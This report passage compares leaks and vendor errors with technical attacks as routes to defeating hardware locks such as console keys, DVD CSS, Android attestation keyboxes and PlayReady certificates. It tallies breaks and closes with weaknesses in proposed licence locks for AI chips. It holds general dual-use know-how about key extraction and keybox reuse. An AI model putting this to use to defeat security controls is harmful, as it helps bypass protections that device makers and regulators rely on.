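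A console developer quoted in a Hacker News discussion also thought journalists had exaggerated. The developer said an attacker would still need either more secrets from the console's fuses or an exploitable bug in the permanent code, and that either would take an immense amount of work.

Nobody has publicly established where the PlayStation 5 keys came from. TechSpot attributed them to "unknown hackers". The CyberSec Guru names two people under the heading "The Source", but says only that they posted details and confirmed the news. On Hacker News, one person asked whether the keys came from a break-in at Sony or a disgruntled employee. Others replied that every console must contain these keys, so someone had probably extracted them. One commenter described forcing the chip into a test mode by disturbing its operation, but offered no evidence that anyone had done this here. Extraction is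 more likely, because fail0verflow had already extracted similar keys, but a leak remains possible.

Another reader asked why Sony hadn't put several keys in the chip so that an update could switch to a fresh one. The answer was that a hardware attack usually recovers the spare keys too, and that a factory that leaked one key would probably leak the spares as well.

Sony had not commented as of the first days of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The CyberSec Guru advised owners who hoped for a jailbreak to disconnect their consoles from the internet, and predicted a revised model for late that year. It also promoted an old game, *Star Wars: Racer Revenge*, as a way into consoles with firmware 12.00 or earlier. Exploiting the flaw in that game's software is a separate technical attack that takes effect long after start-up, so a jailbreak that begins with the game may make little or no use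 of the published keys.

### The DVD player key

When a system has many licensees, its keys are only as safe as the most careless licensee keeps them. DVDs used the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption system that gave each licensed manufacturer its own player key. Every disc contained about 400 encrypted copies of its disc key, one for each possible player key, so any licensed player could unlock one of them. To revoke a player key, the licensing body could leave the matching copy off new discs, but the key would still work on old ones.

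In 1999, hackers found that XingDVD, a program for playing DVDs on Windows, contained its player key with almost no protection. DeCSS, a free program for decrypting DVDs, appeared that October. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that the encryption was so weak that an ordinary PC could work out a disc's key without any player key, which made revoking Xing's key pointless.

The Xing key falls between a leak and an extraction. Xing did not release it separately, and the hackers had to analyse the company's program to find it, but Xing had shipped it without the protection that other licensees used. This mistake only sped up the breaking of CSS, because Stevenson's method would have broken the system anyway. The consequences were also greater than with HDCP. According to a report quoted by Schneier, CSS could run in software, so a free program was enough to defeat it, while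 using the HDCP key required custom hardware.

### Android attestation keys

Android phones and tablets contain a key for attestation, which lets a device prove to a server that it is genuine and that its operating system is unmodified. A bank's app, for example, can refuse to work on a phone that fails this check. Someone with a copy of another device's key can make a modified phone pass and so use the app, though the key does not unlock the phone's bootloader.

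*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that Google supplied these keys and that manufacturers had to install them in the factory. Many devices share each key, because a key unique to one device would let apps track that device's owner. People who trade these keys call the file containing a key and its certificates a "keybox".

*Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking attestations, describes how a keybox can leak. Manufacturers normally encrypt each keybox for one device, so a copy is useless on any other. Their tools also accept unencrypted keyboxes for testing. If a manufacturer or supplier uses an unencrypted keybox in products, someone can copy the file from one device and use it on others. Google forbids using unencrypted keyboxes in products but cannot always check for them automatically, so it relies partly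 on audits and on the manufacturers' own assurances.

Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) names two common sources of the keys in circulation. Some come from manufacturers, one of which published a firmware package containing a keybox, together with the keys to decrypt it. Attackers extract others after finding a flaw in a device's protected hardware. Guardsquare does not estimate how many come from each.

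Google's public records don't settle whether a key was leaked or extracted either. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and services are supposed to reject any key on it. Barnes and Willden give "accidental disclosure, mishandling, or suspected extraction" as reasons for revoking a key, but the list has a single code, KEY_COMPROMISE, for all three. The sample entry in Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* also has a comment, "Key stored on unsecure system", which would suggest a handling mistake, but comments are optional.

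Google says it usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it. It finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data, watching social media and receiving reports from researchers. It may wait longer if it can first supply the affected phones with new keys, or if many devices share the leaked key, because revoking it makes unmodified phones fail attestation too.

A-SIT Plus reports that people sell unrevoked keyboxes online and that most stop working within days or a couple of weeks of wider use. It considers them badly suited to large criminal campaigns, which would need a constant supply, and more useful to owners who want to modify their own phones. In August 2026, the security company Licel claimed in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* that criminals were using unrevoked keyboxes for identity fraud, and that it detected such keys two months earlier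 on average. Licel sells this information, so it has an interest in making the delay look serious. Its figure is still compatible with Google's, because Google counts from the day it discovers the leak, and a careful user can delay that discovery.

Google is replacing factory keys with Remote Key Provisioning, in which each device generates its own key pair and the factory records only the public key. The device later uses its private key to obtain short-lived attestation certificates from Google over the internet. The factory never holds a private key that could leak, and Google can revoke a single device without affecting the rest of a batch.

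Devices that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Bayton reports that devices using it have had certificates under a new Google root key since 10 April 2026, while devices with factory keys remain under the old one. Services can't reject the old root key without shutting out millions of older phones, so leaked keyboxes will remain somewhat useful until those phones go out of use.

### Streaming video keys

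Streaming services use device keys to decide which devices may play their best-quality films. In July 2025, TorrentFreak reported that a GitHub account called "Widevineleak" had published certificates for two levels of Microsoft's PlayReady. SL2000 is the software version, while SL3000 relies on protected hardware and is used for 4K films. Pirates can use a certificate only if they also have its private key, which lets their software pose as a licensed device.

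According to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*, Microsoft asked GitHub to remove the SL3000 certificates, describing them as part of its product. GitHub deleted the collection and two copies of it. Microsoft did not mention the SL2000 certificates in its request, and they were still online when TorrentFreak published its report.

The takedown showed that the material was genuine but not how it got out. Red Hot Cyber describes the original source as unknown. A factory or device manufacturer could have lost the keys, or someone could have extracted them from poorly protected devices. The account's name suggests an interest in publishing such material but doesn't identify who first obtained it.

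Researchers and hobbyists have extracted keys from the software versions through technical attacks. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, by Gowdiak's company Security Explorations, describes its work on PlayReady. Amazon told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of anyone using the technique against Prime Video. Widevine, Google's competing system, has had similar problems. According to TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*, Google acted in 2020 against a browser extension that captured film keys by intercepting the browser's requests.

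A streaming service can refuse a revoked certificate the next time someone starts a film. It can also act against the customer, as Amazon did when it indefinitely suspended accounts that had used the leaked PlayReady certificates. But revocation can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Android Police reports that after losing their Widevine certification, some Android devices had to go back to the manufacturer, presumably for a new key.

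### A rule for classifying a published key

A key disclosure belongs to the route by which someone first obtained the secret without permission, whatever happened to it afterwards. Four steps apply this rule:

1. **Find out where the secret was.** A signing key should exist only at the maker and its partners, so its publication suggests a leak, unless people could calculate it from something public, as they did with Sony's PlayStation 3 signatures. A key inside every product could have come from either route.
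2. **Look for evidence of how someone first obtained it.** A manufacturer's file that contains the key points to a leak or vendor error. An extraction method that others can repeat points to a technical attack. A maker's confirmation or takedown request shows only that the key is genuine.
3. **Ignore later leaks among outsiders.** If hackers extract a key and then lose control of it, the disclosure is still a technical attack.
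4. **If the evidence does not favour either route, write "unknown".** "Borderline" is for cases in which the facts are reasonably clear but fall between the two routes. "Probable" is for cases with some evidence but no proof.

| Disclosure | Evidence of how someone first obtained the key | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| HDCP master key, 2010 | Detailed account by the people responsible | Technical attack; vendor errors at most accelerating |
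| PlayStation 3 LV0 key, 2012 | Hackers said they found it, but did not say how | Probable technical attack |
| PlayStation 5 start-up keys, 2025 | None beyond the earlier extraction of similar keys | Unknown |
| DVD player key, 1999 | Hackers found it almost unprotected in a licensed program | Borderline; accelerating |
| Android attestation keys, 2025–26 | Manufacturer's files for some, hardware flaws for others | Separate for each key; often unknown |
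| PlayReady SL3000 certificates, 2025 | None | Unknown |

The right label for the HDCP master key was "unknown" from 2010 until the talk in December 2024 provided new evidence. Before then, anyone relying on the headlines and the price of licensed keys would probably have blamed an insider.

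## How common leaks and errors were compared with technical attacks

Every case so far involves a known or suspected leak or vendor error, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how common such routes are. An estimate would require a list of locks chosen without regard to how each was defeated. Nobody appears to have published such a list with a count for each route. The closest published tallies record how long locks lasted and why people attacked them.

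### Published tallies

The most useful tally is by Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project, which put Linux on Microsoft's first console. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) contains his updated version of a table he first showed at a hacker conference in 2007. It covers thirteen devices, from the PlayStation 2 to the iPad, and lists each one's release year, its protections, the time until someone hacked it, the hackers' motive and the side effects.

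Twelve of the devices have a recorded time before they were hacked, with a median of three and a half months. The iPad lasted one day and the PlayStation 3 lasted four years. Better-protected devices generally lasted longer, but Steil noted two exceptions. The GameCube's weak lock survived for a year because hackers were busy with the Xbox, and support for Linux had protected the PlayStation 3.

The table has no column for how each hack was done. Steil attributes none of the hacks to leaked material, but he was writing about motives and had no particular reason to look for leaks.

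Steil also had to decide what counts as a hack. George Hotz got into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010, but Steil dated the hack to PSJailbreak that August because Hotz's method had not led to a working hack. GamesIndustry.biz also considered the console unbroken until PSJailbreak. In their talk, bushing and colleagues used the same table but changed the PlayStation 3's figure from four years to twelve months, counting from when the console was closed to Linux. A count by route depends less on which hack is chosen, because both Hotz's method and PSJailbreak were technical attacks.

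Microsoft's Tony Chen claimed more broadly, in the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that people had modified every earlier console to enable piracy, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had survived for almost six years. He also did not sort the failures by how they happened.

Prado's *Breaking the console* describes about twenty attacks on home consoles, from the NES to the PlayStation 5, and attributes none of them to a leak. He chose representative and popular examples, so they are not a random sample. At least one of his accounts is mistaken, because it says that Atari reverse-engineered Nintendo's lock chip but omits the source code from the Copyright Office, which Hackaday's history of the chip mentions.

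### The Xbox One

Chen's claim about the Xbox One held for several more years. This was partly because Microsoft protected each layer of the console's software separately and kept changing the keys, according to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Someone who broke one version therefore could not use the result to decrypt or run later updates. A leaked decryption key would presumably have gone out of date in the same way. The exception was a small program that Microsoft could not replace because it was in the permanent memory of the console's security processor.

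In March, Schneier (2026) reported in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that Markus Gaasedelen had defeated that program in a technical attack. Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing, so he first had to build his own instruments. TechSpot (2026) called the result the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. None of these accounts mentions leaked material.

Prado reports that the software was broken earlier, in 2024, when people published a way into the kernel of one of the operating systems on the Xbox One and its successor, the Xbox Series. The Xbox One lasted either eleven years or more than twelve, again depending on the definition, but both attacks were technical.

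### A new count

The count below is this report's own. The list of locks came first:

- the major home and handheld consoles with a lock, from the NES to the current generation
- the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and HDCP
- DirecTV's four generations of access cards
- Intel SGX and AMD SEV, which shield programs or virtual machines from whoever runs the computer
- the two PC boot locks, Boot Guard and Secure Boot
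- Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate

A break is a public method that let people do something on ordinary retail devices that the lock was supposed to prevent. Breaking part of a lock is enough. The count includes the 27 locks for which a source documents at least one break. It excludes DirecTV's Period 4 card because no public break is known. It also excludes seven others because it has no source for how they were first broken, if they were: Sega's Saturn, the Wii U, the Nintendo 3DS, the PlayStation Vita, the Switch 2, Blu-ray and SGX.

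The route is "leak" or "vendor error" if the leak or error was the sole cause of the break or made it possible. If the attackers would have succeeded anyway, the route is technical, and the role of the leak or error is at most accelerating.

"Probable technical" marks six consoles whose first break is poorly documented. Their sources give a date or a general outline and don't mention leaked material. "Unknown" marks some locks because nobody has said how the attackers got what they needed. It also marks the two PC boot locks and SEV, because a later break is well documented but an earlier one may have come first.

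| Lock | First public break | Date | Route | Role of leak or error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Atari's Rabbit chip | About 1988 | Leak | Enabling | Rader; Hackaday |
| Super NES | Cartridge that used the lock chip of a genuine game plugged into it | 1990s | Probable technical | None known | Reader comment at Hackaday |
| PlayStation | Added chips that imitated the signal on genuine discs | About 1995 | Technical | None | Prado |
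| Nintendo 64 | Copied or bypassed lock chip | Not dated | Probable technical | None known | Prado |
| Dreamcast | Ordinary CDs that started through a music-disc format | About 2000 | Unknown | Unknown | Prado |
| PlayStation 2 | Added chips and disc swapping | Early 2000s | Technical | None | Prado |
| GameCube | Hobbyist hack | 2002 | Probable technical | None known | Steil |
| Xbox | Start-up code read from a connection between chips | 2002 | Technical | None | Prado |
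| Nintendo DS | Hobbyist hack | 2005 | Probable technical | None known | Steil |
| PSP | Hobbyist hack | 2005 | Probable technical | None known | Steil |
| Xbox 360 | Altered disc-drive firmware, then a hypervisor flaw | 2006 | Technical | None | Steil and reader comments |
| PlayStation 3 | Hypervisor attack, then PSJailbreak | 2010 | Technical | None | Steil |
| Wii | Hobbyist hack about a month after launch | 2006–07 | Probable technical | None known | Steil |
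| PlayStation 4 | Browser and kernel flaws | Late 2010s | Technical | None | Prado |
| Xbox One | Kernel flaw; permanent start-up code defeated by voltage glitches in 2026 | 2024 | Technical | None | Prado; Schneier |
| Switch | Flaw in the permanent start-up code's USB recovery mode | 2018 | Technical | None | Prado |
| PlayStation 5 | Chain of flaws in the Blu-ray player software | Early 2020s | Technical | None | Prado |
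| Xbox Series | Kernel flaw | 2024 | Technical | None | Prado |
| DVD | Player key found in XingDVD | 1999 | Borderline | Accelerating | Previous section |
| DirecTV cards, first three generations (three locks) | Pirate cards and reprogrammed genuine cards | By 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | U.S. Department of Justice; The Register |
| HDCP | Master key calculated from device keys | 2010 | Technical | Accelerating at most | segher and Wanda |
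| Boot Guard | Not established; leaked manifest keys from 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Matrosov and Pagani |
| Secure Boot | Not established; Microsoft's signed policy in 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | slipstream |
| AMD SEV | Not established; EntrySign in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Solar Designer |
| Lite Hash Rate | Nvidia's driver 470.05 | March 2021 | Vendor error | Sole | Legit Reviews |

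### The first break

A leak or vendor error clearly accounts for the first break of only 2 of the 27 locks (7%), the NES and Lite Hash Rate. Technical attacks account for 17, including six probable cases. One lock is borderline and seven are unknown. If all eight fell to leaks or errors, the total would be 10 of 27, or 37%.

The true share is probably near the bottom of this range, perhaps one in ten. The DirecTV pirates' methods seem to have been technical. The Department of Justice says hackers developed ways around the cards, though it does not say what information they started with. Researchers had studied the PC boot locks and SEV for years before the breaks in the table, so each had probably already been broken by technical means.

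The Dreamcast is harder to judge. Prado writes that enthusiasts learned to use its music-disc format and to scramble programs the way Sega did, but doesn't explain how they learned the scrambling. They could have worked it out from the console's behaviour, or found it in Sega's development tools, since anyone making such a disc officially would have needed to scramble the program.

Counting the six probable cases as unknown would raise the top of the range to 16 of 27, or 59%. The sources contain no evidence that any of the six began with a leak, but the first breaks of consoles from twenty years ago are not fully documented.

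The table below shows how much the result depends on the list. The low figures count borderline and unknown cases as technical, and the high figures count them as leaks or errors.

| Locks and breaks included | Locks | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break, all locks | 27 | 2 (7%) | 10 (37%) |
| First break, consoles only | 18 | 1 (6%) | 2 (11%) |
| First break, other locks only | 9 | 1 (11%) | 8 (89%) |
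| First break, with DirecTV's three cards as one lock | 25 | 2 (8%) | 8 (32%) |
| Any break, all locks | 27 | 5 (19%) | 13 (48%) |
| Any break, consoles only | 18 | 2 (11%) | 5 (28%) |
| Any break, other locks only | 9 | 3 (33%) | 8 (89%) |

There is strong evidence that technical attacks usually came first for consoles. For the other nine locks, the evidence allows almost any answer, because eight of them were defeated by a leak or error, are borderline cases, or have an unknown cause.

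Including the seven locks without a source would probably lower the share for leaks and errors. Technical attacks are generally credited with the best-known breaks of Blu-ray, SGX, the Wii U, the 3DS and the Vita, and the Saturn relied on a disc check much like the PlayStation's. If all six were first defeated by technical attacks, the range would be 6% to 30%. The seventh, the Switch 2, would barely change the result either way.

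### Any break in a lock's life

A lock that first fell to a technical attack may later suffer a leak. Counting the locks with at least one break that depended on a leak or error gives a higher share, 19% to 48%. Three locks join the NES and Lite Hash Rate in the low figure:

- **PlayStation 3:** a diagnostic program from Sony's service kit probably enabled downgrading.
- **Boot Guard:** leaked manifest keys were an enabling or nearly sole cause, depending on who had access to the PC.
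- **Secure Boot:** Microsoft's signed policy was the sole cause on locked devices, and PKfail enabled attacks on PCs.

The high figure adds eight more locks. Five are locks whose first break might have been a leak or error: the DVD system, the Dreamcast and DirecTV's three cards. It also includes SEV, because EntrySign is a borderline case, and the PSP, because of the circulating copies of Sony's service software.

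The eighth case, the Xbox 360, is borderline. One of its best-known hacks used a debugging connection that, according to Prado, Microsoft had left exposed and enabled for a short time during start-up. This resembles Lenovo's failure to end manufacturing mode, since both companies left a factory function open in a retail product. But the console behaved as Microsoft had designed it, and the hackers needed several other weaknesses.

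Neither figure includes the PlayStation 5's published start-up keys, because no known break has used them. Both figures also exclude HDCP, because the manufacturers' mistakes at most sped up the work of breaking it.

This way of counting overstates the importance of leaks in one respect, because a single leak is enough for a lock to be counted under leaks, however many technical attacks also broke it. At least four of the five locks in the low figure were also broken by technical attacks. Lite Hash Rate, the clearest case of vendor error on the list, was broken once by Nvidia's own driver and three times by miners' technical work. If every break were counted separately, technical attacks would far outnumber leaks and errors.

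The first-break count has the opposite fault, because it leaves out a leak that comes second, even one that does more damage than the original attack. On the PlayStation 3, for example, the recovered private keys outlasted PSJailbreak.

Leaks can also defeat a lock sooner than technical attacks do. Driver 470.05 defeated the RTX 3060's limit less than three weeks after the card went on sale, about five months before miners found the first partial bypass. A maker cannot reliably judge how long a lock will last from its technical strength, because an error can happen on any day, including the day of release.

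### Breaks that nobody published

The count includes only public breaks. A reader of Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021) pointed to a report that a developer had opened Sony's debugging menu on a retail console and did not plan to release the method. That break became known because the developer showed the result. Other people keep their breaks secret for longer, as the Three Musketeers did with the PlayStation 3's LV0 key.

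In the discussion below Steil's article, one commenter claimed that an early Xbox hack had circulated privately to load pirated games before its public release as a Linux loader. Another reader disputed the broader claim that money and piracy motivated most hacks, and said that businesses usually exploited work hobbyists had already done. The table can only give the date a hack became public, and that version may not be the original.

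More leaks than technical attacks probably stay secret. Someone who finds a flaw can present it at a conference and gain a reputation, as Gaasedelen did, while an employee who sells a key risks being fired or prosecuted, and the buyer has reason to protect the source. But some leaks are public by nature. Anyone could download Clevo's update package or Nvidia's driver, and extortionists publish stolen data to pressure the victim.

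A count of phones might also miss many technical attacks, because companies that sell phone-unlocking tools pay for technical methods and keep them secret. The list contains few phone locks, which is one reason to think hidden leaks are the bigger omission here.

### Leaks that look like clever work

A leak can be left out of the record. For example, a reader who tallied attacks from Prado's article would count the NES case as a technical attack.

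Hackaday readers still argue about whether Atari needed the source code. One says several people involved described a version that was running before Atari saw the code. Another has heard from former engineers that they had almost finished. A third cites the leftover instructions in Rabbit. Those instructions are stronger evidence than second-hand recollections from people with a reason to defend their work.

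A reader who had worked in a university's chip laboratory recalled in a comment that a company making unlicensed games had offered the laboratory tens of thousands of dollars to analyse Nintendo's chip. The laboratory declined. If Atari or anyone else could have bought that work elsewhere, the leak only saved time, and the table should list its role as "accelerating" instead of "enabling". The route would then count as technical, and Lite Hash Rate would be the only clear case in 27.

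Hackers' own accounts also need to be read with care. An anonymous commenter on Steil's article claimed to have developed a console hack for piracy and to have built in obstacles to pirated games only as cover. Someone who misrepresents a motive to avoid trouble might also leave out a stolen manual or a borrowed development unit. Even if the commenter's claim is false, hackers have a reason to hide such help, and these omissions would make the published attacks look more technical than they were.

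### Extracted keys that people call leaks

The opposite mistake is common in headlines, as with the HDCP master key.

Steil's table lists "leaked keys" as the side effect of the Xbox 360 hack. According to a reply below the article, the hack let people read certain keys out of the console, and they then used those keys to cheat. A technical attack exposed the keys, so a researcher who searched tables like this for the word "leaked" would misclassify the case as a leak.

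Mistaking extractions for leaks and mistaking leaks for technical attacks do not necessarily cancel out. The first error mostly affects keys, and somebody can often correct it later by repeating the extraction. The second is harder to detect because the stolen document may never appear. The Xbox One can be classed as a technical attack with comparative confidence because Gaasedelen described his method publicly. The classification of the 1990s pirate card is less reliable, since its makers had good reason to disclose as little as possible.

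### The choice of locks

Two-thirds of the locks in the count are consoles, and consoles attract an unusual number of capable attackers. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes them as a particularly interesting case study for security research. They are also cheap and easy to buy, and because they are identical, one person's method works for millions of others.

Steil, in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, adds a reason specific to the first Xbox. Microsoft used a single lock against pirates, Linux users and hobbyist programmers, so groups with little in common all had to get past the same protection. The Xbox was the first console of its generation to have its protection broken. When so many people are working on a lock, a technical attack has a good chance of coming before any leak.

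That advantage shrinks if few people own the device or care about opening it. Fewer hobbyists would attack a lock on expensive equipment in guarded buildings, but the lock's maker would still employ engineers, hire suppliers and sign releases. Leaks and errors could then account for a larger share of the breaks even if they were no more frequent. The count cannot test this because it includes almost no such locks.

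Including phones would also change the result. Makers have sold thousands of models, and there is no clear way to choose which ones belong on a short list. Leaks would make up a large share of the cases if each leaked Qualcomm programmer counted as a separate lock, but counting all Android phones as one lock would add only a single case.

A list of the cases in the earlier sections would be even worse. It would show that leaks and errors defeated most locks, but only because those cases came from a search for leaks and errors. Adding every lock that has not yet been defeated would lower the share for both routes but would help little in judging their relative importance.

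### Stolen keys in ordinary software

Ordinary Windows software provides many more cases, though they don't involve hardware locks. A software company buys a certificate from a certificate authority, which is supposed to check the buyer's identity, and signs its programs with the matching private key. Windows and antivirus products treat programs with a valid signature as more trustworthy, so malware authors want valid signatures too.

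In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras tried to establish how malware comes to carry code signatures. The study is dated, because most of the malware it examined is from before 2015 and certificate authorities have since adopted stricter rules for storing keys. But it is still a rare attempt to sort abused signatures by cause.

The researchers started with about 70 million files that had triggered Symantec's antivirus software and looked for those with signatures. They removed adware and similar nuisances, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products flagged as malicious. This left 325 samples, of which 189 had a correct signature. Those 189 were signed with 111 certificates.

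The researchers then looked at what else each certificate had signed. If it had signed both malware and harmless programs, a legitimate company had probably lost control of it. If it had signed only malware, the malware's author had probably obtained it by fraud. In that case, they searched business directories to see whether the author had posed as a real company or used a shell company.

| How malware authors got a valid signature | Certificates | Share |
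|---|---|---|
| Stolen or otherwise compromised key | 72 | 64.9% |
| Certificate bought in a real company's name | 22 | 19.8% |
| Certificate bought through a shell company | 5 | 4.5% |
| Malware on a developer's machine, included in a signed program | 3 | 2.7% |
| Not classified | 9 | 8.1% |

The researchers emailed 23 of the companies whose keys seemed to be compromised. Eight replied, and all confirmed that the certificate was theirs. Only three had known about the abuse. One company said that all its developers had access to the machines that held its keys, the kind of arrangement Cooper and colleagues warn against.

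The 65% figure could be too low, because a stolen certificate would look fraudulent if the researchers had found none of the harmless programs it had signed. They were more confident about the compromised certificates than about the shell companies, because the business directories they used were incomplete.

More importantly, the figure is not comparable with the 7% to 37% for hardware locks. The study counted a certificate among the 111 only if it had produced a correct signature, which excluded most technical attacks at the start. Only 58% of the samples had a correct signature. The other 136 had malformed signatures, which many attackers had copied from another program. Such a signature fails the check, but Kim and colleagues found that adding one to known ransomware made 34 antivirus products miss at least some of it.

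Certificate authorities had revoked only 15% of the compromised certificates, compared with 41% of those bought in another company's name and 80% of those bought through shell companies. Revoking a compromised certificate can also invalidate its owner's genuine programs, while a fraudulently bought one has no honest users to affect. Microsoft faced the same conflict over revoking its old boot managers.

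A much larger successor study shows that little is known about most cases. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware, and found 23,252 abused certificates from public certificate authorities. They used the authorities' published reasons for revocation to help identify the cause.

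Zhao and colleagues could assign a cause to only 602 of the 23,252 certificates, leaving 97% unspecified. Of the 602, 284 (47%) involved a stolen key, 193 a stolen identity and 125 a fake one. In the 2017 study, stolen and compromised keys made up 71% of certificates, excluding nine that were unclassified. The share may have fallen because companies now guard their keys better, but the two studies chose their files and sorted their certificates differently.

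## What proposals for restricted AI chips assume about keys, staff and releases

Almost none of the broken locks in the count were on expensive equipment in guarded buildings, where most advanced AI chips are. Researchers have proposed locks for these chips, mainly to help the United States enforce its ban on selling the most powerful ones to China. No government has required such a lock yet, so there are no failures to examine, and this section looks at the designs and their assumptions instead.

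### How offline licensing works

In offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has a signed allowance from a regulator, and it can check the allowance without an internet connection. Petrie describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each allowance, or licence, is a small file that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor works. The regulator signs the file, and the chip uses it as follows:

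1. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, compares the ID with the chip's own, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used.
3. The firmware records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, then adds the cycles to a meter.
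4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under eight days.

Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for security and policy researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a design from the research organisation RAND that would slow an unlicensed AI chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it.

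Petrie's lock relies on two signing keys. The regulator's key can only sign licences, but the manufacturer's key is more powerful because it can sign firmware that accepts a different regulator's key or does not require a licence.

Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limit because it would not have to recognise what a program was doing. That would remove one weakness of the mining limit but would not prevent a signing mistake like the one with driver 470.05.

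### What could escape or go wrong

| Leak or error | What it would allow | What the proposals say |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's key leaks | Forged licences for any chip whose ID the forger knows | Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators |
| The manufacturer's key leaks | Firmware without a licence check, on every chip that trusts the key | Petrie says the manufacturer must keep it secure, but not how |
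| The manufacturer signs a build without the check | Unlicensed use on every chip that still accepts that build | Petrie recommends testing each version thoroughly |
| An engineering unlock leaks | Unlicensed use on every chip that accepts the unlock | Petrie does not discuss it |
| A development unit escapes | Unlicensed use of that unit, and a way to study the check | Petrie does not discuss it |
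| An insider alters the firmware | The same as a build without the check, possibly hidden | Petrie names a recruited employee as a risk but offers no specific remedy |

If a regulator's private key leaked, the damage would depend on where the chip stores the matching public key. Petrie puts the public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update, though owners who are forging licences have no reason to install one. O'Gara and colleagues would put it in memory that nobody can modify. A thief with the manufacturer's key then couldn't substitute a different regulator's key, but the manufacturer couldn't replace the key after a leak either, as with the fused Boot Guard hashes.

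A more ambitious design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, moves the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors, would control essential parts of the chip and shut them down when the allowance ran out. A stolen firmware key would then not be enough to remove the check. However, the regulator's public key would be part of the circuit, and a fault in the blocks would affect every chip already made.

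### Why tampering gets more attention

Petrie lists eight groups of attacks on offline licensing, and only one concerns leaked keys and insiders. The others include reusing a licence, interfering with the meter and disabling the mechanism that stops the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues say even less about leaks. Their list of attacks on licensing includes forged and reused licences, tampering with meters and bypassing the mechanism that slows the chip, but not theft of either signing key. Their chapter on challenges covers physical tampering, privacy, practical constraints such as cost, and future changes in technology. They recommend running the enforcement code on well-protected components such as hardware security modules, which would protect that code on the owner's premises but not the signing key in the manufacturer's offices.

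The proposals emphasise physical tampering because a usage restriction has to withstand the chip's user, whereas much earlier work on chip security protected the user's secrets from other people. Defending a chip against someone who has it on a laboratory bench is also an unsolved research problem, while good practice for guarding signing keys already exists. These are sound reasons to research tampering, but many companies that could have followed good practice for keys did not.

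Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) designs also focus on tampering. According to Ansari, they would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor the chip's instructions and data. If someone broke in, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. The designers admit that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

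The enclosure does not protect against a bad update with a valid signature. But the designers also recommend open-source components, such as OpenTitan or the CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra, so that outsiders can examine how the processor enforces its rules. An open design also means that a stolen design document reveals little that is not already public.

Ansari's own threat analysis comes closest to treating leaks as a main danger. It sorts attackers into three tiers:

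- **Commercial companies** would mostly look for weak firmware checks and flaws in how the chip validates licences.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** could also measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail.
- **States** could open chips and edit their circuits in specialised laboratories.

Circuit editing is slow, and even a state could hardly do it to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. In such a compromise, someone adds a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, and it spreads through a whole production run.

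Most of the leaks in earlier sections were less sophisticated. Nobody needed a laboratory to obtain Clevo's keys, for example. Ranking attackers by their equipment therefore underestimates what an ordinary company could do after such a leak. Ansari suggests signed firmware and secure boot as defences against commercial companies, but these work only while the manufacturer's key stays secret.

### Requiring several signatures

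Petrie suggests a licence could need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Suppose three regulators each have one key, a chip accepts any licence with two of their signatures, and each key has a 5% chance of leaking while the chips are in use. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate.

A forger needs at least two of the keys. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two keys leak is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The chance that all three leak is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance that at least two leak is therefore 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key.

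Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk to about 0.01%, but one lost key or uncooperative regulator could stop every chip. Requiring two of three is a compromise that lets the system keep working without one regulator.

The calculation assumes that a leak at one regulator does not make a leak at another more likely. That may be wrong if the regulators buy the same key-storage device, hire the same contractor or use the same signing software. One AMI test key ended up in products from six PC companies because they all got it from the same supplier.

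Suppose that such a supplier has a 2% chance of exposing all three keys at once, and that the regulators' own mistakes bring each key's total risk back to 5%. The result is then much worse:

| Arrangement | Chance that someone can forge licences |
|---|---|
| One key | 5% |
| Two of three keys, independent leaks | 0.7% |
| Two of three keys, 2% chance that a shared supplier exposes all of them | 2.3% |
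| Two of three keys, every leak exposes all of them | 5% |

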